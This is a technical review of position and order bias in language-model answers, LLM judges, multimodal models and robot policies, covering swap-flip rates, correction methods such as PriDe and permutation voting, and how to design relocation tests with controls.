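The position gap is a difference between averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, followed individual answers instead. They gave each model 1,700 difficult questions, with 4 to 32 options, in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each label moved with its option, so a preference for a particular letter would not make the model change its choice. (In Li and colleagues' tests, the letters stayed with the slots.)

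When the order was reversed, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62, and on 52 other questions it switched from one wrong option to another. In total, 10% of its choices changed, but its net gain was only six right answers. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 choices, with a net gain of 26 right answers.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a language model may answer differently when asked the same thing twice. Song and colleagues therefore also sent each question eight times in its original order. Their clearest evidence comes from 12 models that imitate Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, and score the options directly instead of writing an answer. With the order fixed, these models chose the same option all eight times on 91.9 to 100% of the questions. Across the eight different orders, they lost 23.2 to 64.2% of the answers they had initially got right.

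High accuracy can also make a bias hard to detect. If a model changes its choice when the options are rotated, at least one of its answers is wrong, so Ok and colleagues' flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy over all rotations. With four options and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) ran four commercial models on every order of the options, in 24,000 calls, and could detect slot bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60 and 95%. Tamba advises reading an even score above that range as "not measurable, not unbiased". Leading models score above that range on standard MMLU, so their small English gaps in Li and colleagues' study are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear.

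### Does longer reasoning help?

Li and colleagues call models that reason at length "nearly immune" to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across answer slots in its thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4 was already so even with the ordinary step-by-step prompt that its thinking mode left little room for improvement.

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports nearly the opposite: within a model, position bias rises with the length of the reasoning. A model with an average bias score as low as 0.019 can still score 0.071 on the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning. If the average weights all questions equally, the other three quarters must average (4 × 0.019 − 0.071)/3, or about 0.002, so nearly all of the bias would be in that quarter.

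The two findings needn't conflict, since one compares a model with and without reasoning and the other compares its short and long reasoning chains. Reasoning can also affect a model's overall lean toward certain slots differently from its individual answers. Hanna and Feng found that reasoning reduced the standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy across slots on MMLU from 5.56 to 0.81 points. But the model's flip rate, the share of questions on which its choice differed across the four rotations, barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning lowered the flip rate from 20.3% to 13.1%.

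Harder questions could explain both the long reasoning and the bias, because a model is likely to write more when a question is difficult for it and is also more likely to choose by position. There is good evidence for the link between difficulty and bias. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, choices changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, even among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

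Position bias could also make reasoning longer. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models form a first guess immediately and tend to reflect excessively when later reasoning contradicts it. The study didn't examine option order, but a first guess that came from a favoured slot could lead to the same excessive reflection.

To separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of harder questions, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change only the amount of reasoning. *More Thinking, More Bias* does this with a truncation experiment, which cuts the model's reasoning short. If the model favours a slot less when it has to answer early, difficulty can't fully explain the bias, because the question is no easier. If the bias is equally strong wherever the reasoning is cut, that would suggest the long reasoning was a result of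 hard questions and not a cause of the bias.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) uses another version of this design. It gave seven models the same questions with thinking limits of 0 to 8,192 tokens and measured how much they actually reasoned. No model's bias reliably declined as its reasoning grew longer. But the test covered cognitive biases of the kind psychologists study in people, so the result may not apply to answer slots. Question difficulty remains a serious alternative explanation for the link between reasoning length and position bias.

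### Sound and pictures

Models that process sound or images have similar problems. Lin and colleagues tested six audio models on three benchmarks, putting the right answer in each of the four slots. They also used spoken versions of the benchmarks, in which a synthetic voice read out the questions and options. Accuracy varied by about 5 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash and two Qwen models, and by up to nearly 24 points for Phi-4-Multimodal, which often favoured A and avoided D.

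The models' slot preferences did not always carry over from text to speech. Voxtral-Mini-3B tended to avoid D in written questions but favoured it in spoken ones. The larger Voxtral model had much the same preferences as the text model it was built on, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni-7B differed from its text counterpart. Removing the answer letters usually lowered accuracy and did not consistently reduce the bias, so the letters can't be its only source.

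Among vision-language models, the effect of answer position varies widely by model family. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, the ratio of worst-slot to best-slot accuracy was 0.33 to 0.67 for LLaVA models and at least 0.85 for Qwen models. For two small InternVL models, the ratio was nearly as high as Qwen's with two options but fell as low as 0.56 with three or four. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen vision-language models and found them sensitive to the order of the options and to the order of image and text.

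The effect of option order also depends on the images. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) put each question's options in five random orders. Reordering changed 5.0% of a model's answers on A-OKVQA, a set of general questions about pictures, and 24.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask each question with the options in several orders and combine the answers, by majority vote or by averaging each option's probability. Using every possible order is the most thorough method, but it quickly becomes impractical. Rotating the options takes far fewer runs and still puts each option in each slot once. Another approach is to estimate the model's preference for each letter, called its prior, and correct for it. The table shows the average number of model runs per question.

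| Method | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Every order (full permutation) | 24 | 3,628,800 |
| Every rotation (cyclic permutation) | 4 | 10 |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 |
| Prior estimated by rotating 5% of the questions | 1.15 | 1.45 |

For Phi-4-Multimodal on the audio benchmark MMAR, voting over the four rotations of the answer options raised accuracy from 43.2% to 48.6%, and voting over all 24 orders raised it to 51.5%. Gemini-2.0-Flash gained much less on MMAU, rising from 74.2% to 75.2% with the rotations and to 75.7% with all 24 orders, so the 20 additional runs per question added half a point.

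Khan and colleagues compared running a model more times with storing it more precisely, based on how much weight data the computer has to read. Averaging over four rotations raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy by 5.3 points at full precision and by 12.6 points at 4 bits. Four runs at 6 bits read about 1.6 times as much data as one full-precision run and scored 55.9% instead of 49.4%. At 4 bits or fewer, however, increasing precision worked better than adding more orders for the same amount of data read.

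Rotations can't remove every order effect, because they mostly keep the same options next to each other. Khan and colleagues checked this by averaging separately over the rotations of the original order and the rotations of the reversed order. At full precision, the two averages still gave different answers on 19% of questions, compared with 42% for a pair of single orders.

The best-known prior correction is PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It estimates the prior from a small sample of reordered questions and divides it out of the rest:

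corrected probability of a letter ∝ original probability / prior.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.35, but its prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.0 for A and 1.75 for B, so the corrected answer is B. The method takes little compute, but it needs the letter probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

In Ok and colleagues' tests, dividing out the prior roughly halved the variation in accuracy across slots, and so did combining each order with its reverse. Combining orders also removed about a third of the flips, while the prior correction removed almost none, because it shifts every question in the same direction and leaves the model just as unsure. Correcting for the prior and then combining orders evened out accuracy further.

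Jeong and colleagues estimate a model's preference for certain slots without any test questions. Their method, SCOPE, sends the model many prompts with no meaningful content and records which slots the model picks. It then places the right answers mostly in the slots the model picks least, and tends to keep the most similar wrong option away from the right one. Setup takes many model calls, but after that the method needs only one run per question. It doesn't need probabilities.

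The placement rule may overcorrect, though. Suppose a model picks the four slots 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time when it guesses. If the chance of placing the right answer in a slot is inversely proportional to these figures, the right answer appears in those slots 12, 16, 24 and 48% of the time, and the model's guesses are right 19% of the time. If right answers were spread evenly across the slots, its guesses would be right 25% of the time, whatever its preference. SCOPE therefore penalises a model for having a preference, which makes it less suitable for comparing what two models know. The estimate of a model's preference could also be wrong for real questions if that preference changes once there is content to consider.

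None of these methods guarantees a better answer. Ok and colleagues found that combining orders reduced flips partly by producing the same wrong answer each time. Song and colleagues found that voting brought only modest gains for Jev, and that answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were still often wrong.

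## Order effects when a model compares candidates

Unlike multiple-choice questions, many comparisons have no answer key. Developers often ask a language model to decide which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, or which of two summaries is better. Researchers call such a model a judge. Developers use judges to rank models and label training data, so if the order of the texts sways a judge, the errors carry over into the rankings and the models trained on that data.

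### Judging every pair twice

A typical prompt contains a question or source text, two candidates labelled A and B, and a request to name the better one. To check for an order effect, a researcher sends the prompt again with the candidates swapped. A model that judges by content picks the same text both times. If the model instead picks the same slot both times, it has reversed its verdict even though neither text changed. The researcher doesn't need to know which text is better to detect this error, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right.

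The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders. A judge has a net preference if one slot wins more often than the other across all verdicts. As with answer slots, a judge can flip without having a net preference. The table shows invented verdicts from two judges on four pairs of texts, X and Y.

| Pair | Judge 1, X first | Judge 1, Y first | Judge 2, X first | Judge 2, Y first |
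|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 3 | X | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | Y | Y | X |

Both judges flip on pairs 3 and 4, so both have a swap-flip rate of 50%. Judge 1 picks the first slot in six of its eight verdicts, a clear net preference. Judge 2 picks it in four of eight, because its two flips go in opposite directions. If F₁ is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first slot twice, and F₂ the share on which it picks the second slot twice, then

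swap-flip rate = F₁ + F₂

share of verdicts for the first slot = ½ + (F₁ − F₂)/2.

A judge can also be very repeatable and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompt, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Of the 21, it also had the strongest net preference for one slot, whose share of wins was 19 points away from 50%.

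Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why a single order isn't enough. In their model, θ is how strongly the judge prefers text A to text B, and β is the pull of the first slot. The log-odds that A beats B are

2θ + 2β when A comes first

2θ − 2β when B comes first.

One order gives only the sum or the difference of θ and β. With both orders, adding the two lines isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β. A judge that always picks the more probable text will flip whenever β is larger than θ in magnitude. Suppose β is 0.3. If θ is 0.1, text A has a 69% chance of winning in first place and a 40% chance in second, so the winner changes. If θ is 0.5, the chances are 83% and 60%, so A wins both times. A judge with a fixed bias can therefore have a high swap-flip rate on closely matched texts and a low one on others.

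### Three results that seem to disagree

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that position bias had almost disappeared from that year's judges. Using 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, they compared how often verdicts changed when they swapped the answers with how often verdicts changed when they sent the same prompt again. The rate after a swap was 37 points higher for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points higher for GPT-4o, but at most 6 points higher for five models from 2026.

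In a November study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, limiting each summary to about 10% of the article's length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, their swap-flip rates (how often reversing the order changed the verdict) ranged from 24 to 53%.

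In April, LechMazur (2026) published a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. When the order was swapped, the median model changed its choice on 45% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. On average, the models picked the version shown first 63% of the time.

| Study | Texts | Judges | Tie allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukassen and colleagues | Preferred and rejected answers | Five models from 2026 | No | Excess of at most 6 points |
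| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of one article, equal in length | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | No | 24–53% flips |
| LechMazur | Lightly edited versions of one story | Many, including GPT-5.4 | Yes | Median of 45% flips |

### Ties and repeat noise

A judge that finds two texts equally good but has to name a winner may choose by position. The forced verdicts can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues prove that a judge that picks text A 60% of the time might have a real preference in every case, or might see a tie in 90% of cases and split the rest 60 to 40.

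The option to call a tie doesn't explain the disagreement. Lukassen and colleagues' newer judges rarely flipped even though they had no tie option, while LechMazur's often flipped even though they could decline to decide. Declining does lower the flip rate. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate in LechMazur's benchmark, at 20%, but it decided only 55% of the pairs.

Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" answer reduced outright reversals in seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. But judges then sometimes declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Counting these cases along with reversals, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations, including from 27% to 39% for GPT-5-mini in one layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70% in one layout, so merely offering a tie can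 change how a judge chooses between A and B.

The tie option worked better when the judge first wrote a separate assessment of each summary and then compared them on one criterion at a time. Disagreement fell by 44 to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without the tie option or the separate assessments. But the judges mostly declared ties, and they named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons.

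Repeat noise matters more for some judges than for others. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles, so the noise can be subtracted roughly as Lukassen and colleagues did. The table covers forced choices with the summaries placed before the article.

| Judge | Verdicts that change after a swap | Verdicts that change on repetition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 1.6% | 44 points |
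| GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 12.8% | 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7% | 4.1% | 29 points |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7% | 14.9% | 9 points |

For GPT-OSS-120b, noise accounts for most of the flips, and the remainder is not far above Lukassen and colleagues' 6 points. Noise explains few of the flips for the other three. It also can't account for GPT-5.4's 66%, since a judge that answered at random would flip on only half of the pairs. Subtracting noise doesn't hide many flips in the October study. The newer judges changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts when a comparison was repeated, so their raw swap-flip rates were at most about 15%.

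### Newer judges and closer texts

The November study doesn't contradict the October claim about models from 2026, because it tested GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and three models from 2025. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was the worst model in LechMazur's benchmark. The October claim also covers only judges that write a short explanation before their verdict. In the same study, Jev and seven other decision models, which write no explanation, all had a position bias. Jev's excess was 8 points, and the highest was 24.

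The texts being compared probably matter at least as much as the age of the judge model. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' pairs, a user asks how far the assistant is from Paris. The preferred answer explains that an AI has no physical location, while the rejected one only expresses uncertainty about the distance. Two lightly edited copies of a story give a judge much less basis for choosing between them.

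The same model's swap-flip rate can vary between datasets. Norman and colleagues measured swap-flip rates on MT-Bench, which contains pairs of chatbot answers, and on JudgeBench, which contains harder pairs with an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 13% of pairs in MT-Bench and 38% in JudgeBench. On Zarei and colleagues' summaries, it flipped on 28% or 46%, depending on the layout. The prompts also differed, but the model's age can't explain this range because the model was the same throughout.

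JudgeBench also shows that texts can be hard to compare even when they are not alike. The difficulty depends on how well the judge can tell them apart, so stronger judges may have little trouble with pairs that are close for weaker ones. The median swap-flip rate of 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, fell by about 40%.

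Different judges still tend to flip on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues estimated that the prompt accounts for about 40% of the variation in flips. The effects of individual prompts on the decision models correlated at 0.95 with their effects on the 2026 judges. These figures also cover other irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, so they aren't specific to order.

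The findings from October and November are therefore compatible. Newer judges seem much less sensitive to order when one answer is visibly better, and a high swap-flip rate on near-copies is weak evidence about ordinary pairs. It would help to run the newest judges on the edited stories and the matched summaries.

### Taking the evidence away

Comparing benchmarks leaves many variables uncontrolled. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino instead took 7,609 Italian questions and removed information in steps. The model first saw a passage containing the answer, along with the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The researchers then removed the passage. Finally, they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily treated one as correct.

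The table shows accuracy with the "correct" answer in first place minus accuracy with it in second place, in percentage points. A positive number means the model did better when that answer came first.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
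| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |

The effect of order grew at each step for every model. Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three levels are too few to establish that. Unusable answers may also explain some of the growth. Without the passage, Llama gave 1,519 more of them when the correct option came second, which could account for 20 of the 37 points in its order effect. But Gemma gave almost no unusable answers, and its order effect still grew at each step.

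The direction of the effect was less regular. Phi-4 did slightly better with the correct answer first, then better with it second, then much better with it first again. Weak evidence seems to increase the influence of position without determining which position the model favors.

In an apparent counterexample from the summaries, Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which a judge flipped were hardly more alike than the pairs it judged consistently (average similarity 0.876 versus 0.868). They suggest that similarity couldn't distinguish the two groups because nearly all the pairs were so close. Similar wording is also an imperfect measure of similar quality, since two summaries can share most of their phrases while only one includes the main finding.

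### Tie-breaking or a worse choice

Letting position decide does little harm if a judge has no preference, but it is more serious if position overrides a preference. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) separate the two cases using temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at temperature 1 its answers vary. They present the options in both orders equally often and count how often each option wins.

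| Preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | One option wins in both orders | The same option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | One slot wins in both orders | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | One slot wins in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

An invented example shows how randomness can uncover a preference. Option a is worth 5 to the model and option b is worth 5.1, but whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the first option, so it looks indifferent when both orders are tested. If a random amount drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the model's preference for it.

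Yin and colleagues asked three small or older models which of two colours suited a child's room, with one pair of colours for each of four levels of quality. At temperature 0, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and quality level. That figure doesn't measure how common the effect is, because the researchers deliberately chose colours that neither won nor lost consistently. More informatively, at temperature 1 the models showed a significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12 combinations. In a similar test with résumés, one candidate was 1.5 times as likely to win as the other.

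Position can override a preference, but these comparisons were close, and "worse" here means worse by the model's own standard. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a judge can choose a plainly worse option. In its test, models choose between an original machine-learning research proposal and a version with a planted flaw. The models often picked the original in only one of the two orders.

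When the more capable models were right in one order, their reasons identified the planted flaw in more than 86% of cases, which suggests they weren't just guessing. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 92%, although another model did the checking. Opus 4.6 could evidently find the flaw, yet it chose the flawed proposal when the order was reversed, so position seems to have done more than break a tie. The same model had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench, at 0.4 points, so a low net preference on one kind of text doesn't guarantee the same on another.

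### Reasoning about gambles

Step-by-step reasoning may help a judge find a real difference between candidates, and Li and colleagues found that it usually reduced position bias on multiple-choice questions. It did not reduce the bias in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), where models choose between risky investments. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Neither is correct, because the choice depends on how much risk one accepts.

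To separate position from taste, Buchanan and Foster use the scores that a model gives to the answers "A" and "B" before it picks one. They fit the equation

score of A − score of B = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR,

where Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR is a difference in risk, measured by the average squared return. The constant α is the advantage that A keeps when the two investments are identical. Since A always comes first, α can't separate the slot from the letter.

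When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason step by step, position bias grew in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth. One possible reason for the growth is that when a model compares candidates, reasoning may only supply arguments for the option it already leaned towards, whereas reasoning about a factual question can uncover the answer. Four small models are too few to settle whether this is right. Order can also affect the reasoning itself. In *Tampered ML*, models thought longer when the original proposal came second, and longer thinking was associated with lower confidence.

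### Is this a position shortcut?

Nobody has shown that position predicted the right answer in these judges' training, but it could have. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used set of good and bad answers, puts every good answer in slot A. Lukassen and colleagues found that the released data of CALM, the benchmark they built on, also always puts the better answer first. Both are test sets, and both teams shuffled the answer order. But a developer who trained a judge on unshuffled data like this would reward it for choosing the first slot.

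Ordinary writing may also contain such patterns. Labruna and colleagues gave their five models pairs of replies from an online debate forum, where only one reply had changed the original poster's mind. All five did much better when the persuasive reply came second. Phi-4's accuracy was 82% in that order and 18% in the other. The researchers suggest that in online discussions, stronger arguments often come after the weaker ones they rebut. If so, the models learned a real regularity, and relying on it led to errors when the researchers set the order. That would be a position shortcut in the full sense, though one learned in general pretraining rather than in training as a judge.

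Other results fit a built-in preference better. In Zarei and colleagues' study, models usually favoured the slot next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary twice on 52% of pairs and the second twice on 1%. With the article last, it picked the first twice on 7% and the second twice on 26%. A habit learned from lopsided answer labels should favour the same slot wherever the article appears. The models in Yin and colleagues' study also switched slots, favouring the first option when both were good and a later one when both were poor. Learning that pattern from the training data would require a complicated coincidence.

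A judge can also behave this way without having been rewarded for it in training. If θ is close to zero, even a tiny β determines the verdict, and β could come from the architecture or from an accident of training. The same question applies to the agents that bought products from the top row of a shop page, because they too had to choose among acceptable options.

Lukassen and colleagues' results come close to testing whether further training introduces position bias. Two of their decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, started from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges. Both had a position bias that Qwen3.8-27B did not have. Further training may have introduced it, but the decision models also received a different form of request and wrote no explanation, and the researchers say their design can't separate these causes.

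A cleaner test would be to train copies of one judge, each with the better text in a different slot, as Yu and colleagues did with the evidence for their retrievers. For now, a built-in preference that shows when the evidence is weak seems to explain the summary results better than a learned convention does. For the debate replies, a learned convention seems at least as good an explanation.

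## How to build a relocation test

Researchers usually design relocation tests for one kind of model at a time, which makes the results hard to compare. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) offers a definition that applies to many of these tests. It defines a model as having a selection bias if its decisions change systematically under an "equivalence-preserving" change to the input, which alters how the task is presented but not its content. Examples are reordering answer options, renaming their labels, swapping two candidates and moving the relevant evidence within a long text.

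The definition also covers changes that move nothing, such as renaming labels. It needs an adjustment for robots and screens, because a model has to change its response when the target moves in order to keep choosing the same target. If a mug is now 20 cm further left, for example, a robot has to reach further left for it. Similarly, when the correct option in a multiple-choice question moves from A to C, the model has to answer C.

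### Moving the target

Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a mug from a table with six marks. In every training demonstration, the mug stood on mark 1, other objects stood on marks 2 to 5, and mark 6 was empty. To test the arm, a researcher moves the mug to mark 6, puts a bowl on mark 1 and keeps everything else the same, including the instruction.

The researcher has to know where the target appeared during training, and the best evidence is a count of its positions in the training data. Without that count, trying the target in every position can reveal a position bias but not its cause.

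Moving only the target can be difficult. Singh and Kanjilal note that the position exchange in the robot benchmark LIBERO-PRO moves two to four objects at once, so any of them could contribute to a failure. Zooming out on a web page moves a button but also shrinks it. Text is easier to control. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes a test that moves only the sentence containing the evidence, then compares each document's score with its score when that sentence comes first.

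The distance of the move also matters, because a test that uses only short moves could miss most of the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' test with empty old places, the robot model π0.5 always closed its gripper on the target first when the target had moved less than 20 cm. It did so in 55% of trials at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% at greater distances. π0, whose attention doesn't follow moved objects, reached 42.5% of the nearest targets but none of the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that what the arm sees close by can adjust a movement towards the old place but not redirect it across the table. *AxisGuide* (2026) similarly reports that another robot model, SmolVLA, succeeded mostly in regions near its training data.

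Only the target's presence should lead the model to choose the new place, so Zhang and colleagues' stricter count excluded arrivals at places where other targets had stood in training.

Someone also has to check that the mug is still the right answer and is no harder to see or grasp. Wang and colleagues reviewed the web pages in *GUI-Perturbed* by hand and kept a step only if all four versions of the page passed. For harder cases, a researcher could ask people to do the task in both arrangements and compare their success.

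How to interpret an error at the old place depends on what is there now. If mark 1 is empty and the arm closes on nothing, it can't have mistaken another object for the mug. A bowl at mark 1 makes that mistake unlikely. A second, similar mug would probably cause more errors, but some of them might come from confusing the two mugs. It therefore makes sense to start with the old place empty or holding a dissimilar object, and to test a similar one later. An answer slot can't stay empty, so the researcher should pick at random which wrong option fills it.

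### Recording where the model went

The researcher should record which position the model selected as well as whether it succeeded. For a robot, this can be where the gripper first closes. For a screen agent, it is the coordinates of the click, and for a multiple-choice question, it is the chosen slot.

Success rates alone can make a model seem more or less reliant on position than it is. When targets had moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached all of them first but completed only 47.5% of the tasks, so going to the old location can't explain those failures. *AxisGuide* avoids this problem by counting contact with the moved object as success, even if the robot fails to grasp it.

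A robot can also pass a benchmark's success check after going to the wrong place. In *RoboRAM*, Wang, Shinde and colleagues (2026) studied robots that keep a memory of the current task while another agent moves the objects. A robot with an outdated memory may close its gripper on nothing where an object used to be, yet still pass the check. The researchers call this a ghost action and don't count such trials as successes. The robot remembers the old location from the same trial, so a ghost action alone isn't evidence of a position shortcut.

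### Controls

Accuracy can drop after the move even if the model doesn't rely on position. The model may do worse after any change to the input, give different answers from run to run, or be unable to do the task at the new position.

To measure sensitivity to change in general, the researcher makes an equally large change that leaves the target in place. In the example, the object on mark 2 moves to mark 6 and the bowl goes on mark 2. Existing benchmarks contain other changes that could serve as controls. According to *OFlow* (2026), the robot benchmark LIBERO-Plus varies the brightness and direction of the light, as well as highlights and shadows. It also moves the camera, but that is a poor control because the mug appears in a different part of the image even though it stays on mark 1. A model that relies on image position may respond as if the mug had moved.

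Repeating a request unchanged measures how much the answers vary by chance. A test should include as many unchanged runs as altered ones, because each additional run is another chance for the answer to change. For this reason, *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' answers, compares three wordings with three identical requests.

Song and colleagues' repeated multiple-choice questions show how much a control with identical requests can matter. Across eight identical requests, the language model GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42% of the answers it had initially got right, while the decision model Jev 1.14 lost 9%. Across eight option orders, GLM lost 48% and Jev lost 28%. Reordering therefore added only 6 percentage points for GLM and 19 for Jev, although the reordered results alone make GLM look much more sensitive to order.

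The researcher also needs to know that the model could succeed at the new place. An arm that can't reach mark 6 will fail there whatever the model has learned. Testing the model with another object at mark 6 helps only partly if that object stood there in training, because mark 6 is then another habitual place. A better check is to train a copy of the model on demonstrations with the mug in many places. Zhang and colleagues' correction gave other evidence that π0.5 had the ability, because it raised success with moved objects without further training.

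The items for a question-answering model should not be so hard that it mostly guesses or so easy that it almost never makes a mistake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their smallest model's accuracy was too low for Tamba to detect slot bias.

### Errors at the training place

The next table gives invented results for two robots. Each robot had 200 trials with the original scene, 200 with another object moved and 200 with the mug moved.

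| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene: picks up the mug | 190 | 190 |
| Another object moved: picks up the mug | 186 | 104 |
| Mug moved: picks up the mug | 100 | 100 |
| Mug moved: goes to mark 1 | 84 | 20 |
| Mug moved: goes to marks 2–5 | 16 | 80 |

Both robots fail in half of the trials with a moved mug, but for different reasons. If the training place, mark 1, had no special effect, a robot should make about as many errors there as at each of the other wrong marks. Robot A averaged 4 errors at each of marks 2 to 5 but made 84 at mark 1, which is 80 more than expected. Robot B averaged 20 at each of the other marks and made 20 at mark 1, so it had no excess. It also did almost as badly when the researcher moved a different object. Robot A appears to have a position shortcut, while Robot B is fragile in general.

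A small excess may be due to chance. If 100 errors fall randomly on five marks, each mark gets 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 26 would not be surprising, but 84 is 16 standard deviations above the average.

Errors may also cluster at some places for reasons unrelated to training. For instance, mark 1 might be nearest to the arm's resting position. The researcher can check this by repeating the test with an object that stood on mark 3 in training. If most errors are now at mark 3, the object's position in training is the likely explanation. If they are still at mark 1, the arm seems to go to that mark whatever the target is.

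This diagnostic requires at least two wrong positions. A judge that compares two texts has only one wrong position to choose, so all its errors fall there and the researcher has to rely on the controls.

### Position gap, PSI and flip rate

Different summary measures can make the same results look very different. The table compares the position gap with PSI, which is that gap divided by the highest accuracy, on four invented sets of scores. The edge–middle gap, which He and colleagues list for long texts, is the average score at the first and last positions minus the lowest score in between.

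| Accuracy at positions 1–4 (%) | Average (%) | Position gap (points) | PSI | Edge–middle gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 70, 70 | 75 | 20 | 0.22 | 10 |
| 45, 35, 35, 35 | 37.5 | 10 | 0.22 | 5 |
| 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 | 30 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same PSI, because each loses 22% of its best score at its worst positions. The position gap is twice as large for the first model, which loses 20 correct answers per 100 questions, while the second loses 10. The gap is more informative for someone deciding whether to use a model, because it gives the actual loss. PSI is more useful for comparing models with different overall accuracy.

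PSI can still mislead when guessing earns points. With four answer options, guessing would score 25%. The weaker model loses half its lead over guessing, which falls from 20 points to 10, while the stronger model loses 31% of its lead, which falls from 65 points to 45. A low PSI may also mean only that a model does badly at every position, and *PosIR* (2026) explains some results on long documents this way.

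The third model gets steadily worse from the first position to the last. It has the largest position gap in the table, but its edge–middle gap is only 5 points because its high score at the first position offsets its low score at the last. The edge–middle gap suits a U-shaped pattern and can miss a preference for one end.

The fourth model may not be robust, even though it appears to be. Suppose a researcher asks each of 100 questions four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and the model gets each question wrong in exactly one position. If it misses 25 questions in each position, its accuracy is 75% in every position, and the position gap and PSI are both zero. But the flip rate, here the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer changes between positions, is 100%. Another model could have the same accuracies and a flip rate of zero if it always got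 the same 75 questions right and never changed its wrong answers to the other 25.

Real results also contain a lot of this cancellation. In Song and colleagues' reversal test, Jev 1.14 changed 409 of its 1,700 choices, but its number of right answers rose by only seven.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a social bias test in which a model could answer a question or choose "unknown". Using one fixed order of the options instead of all three rotations changed the average rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the items, whether the model answered or chose "unknown" depended on the order of the options.

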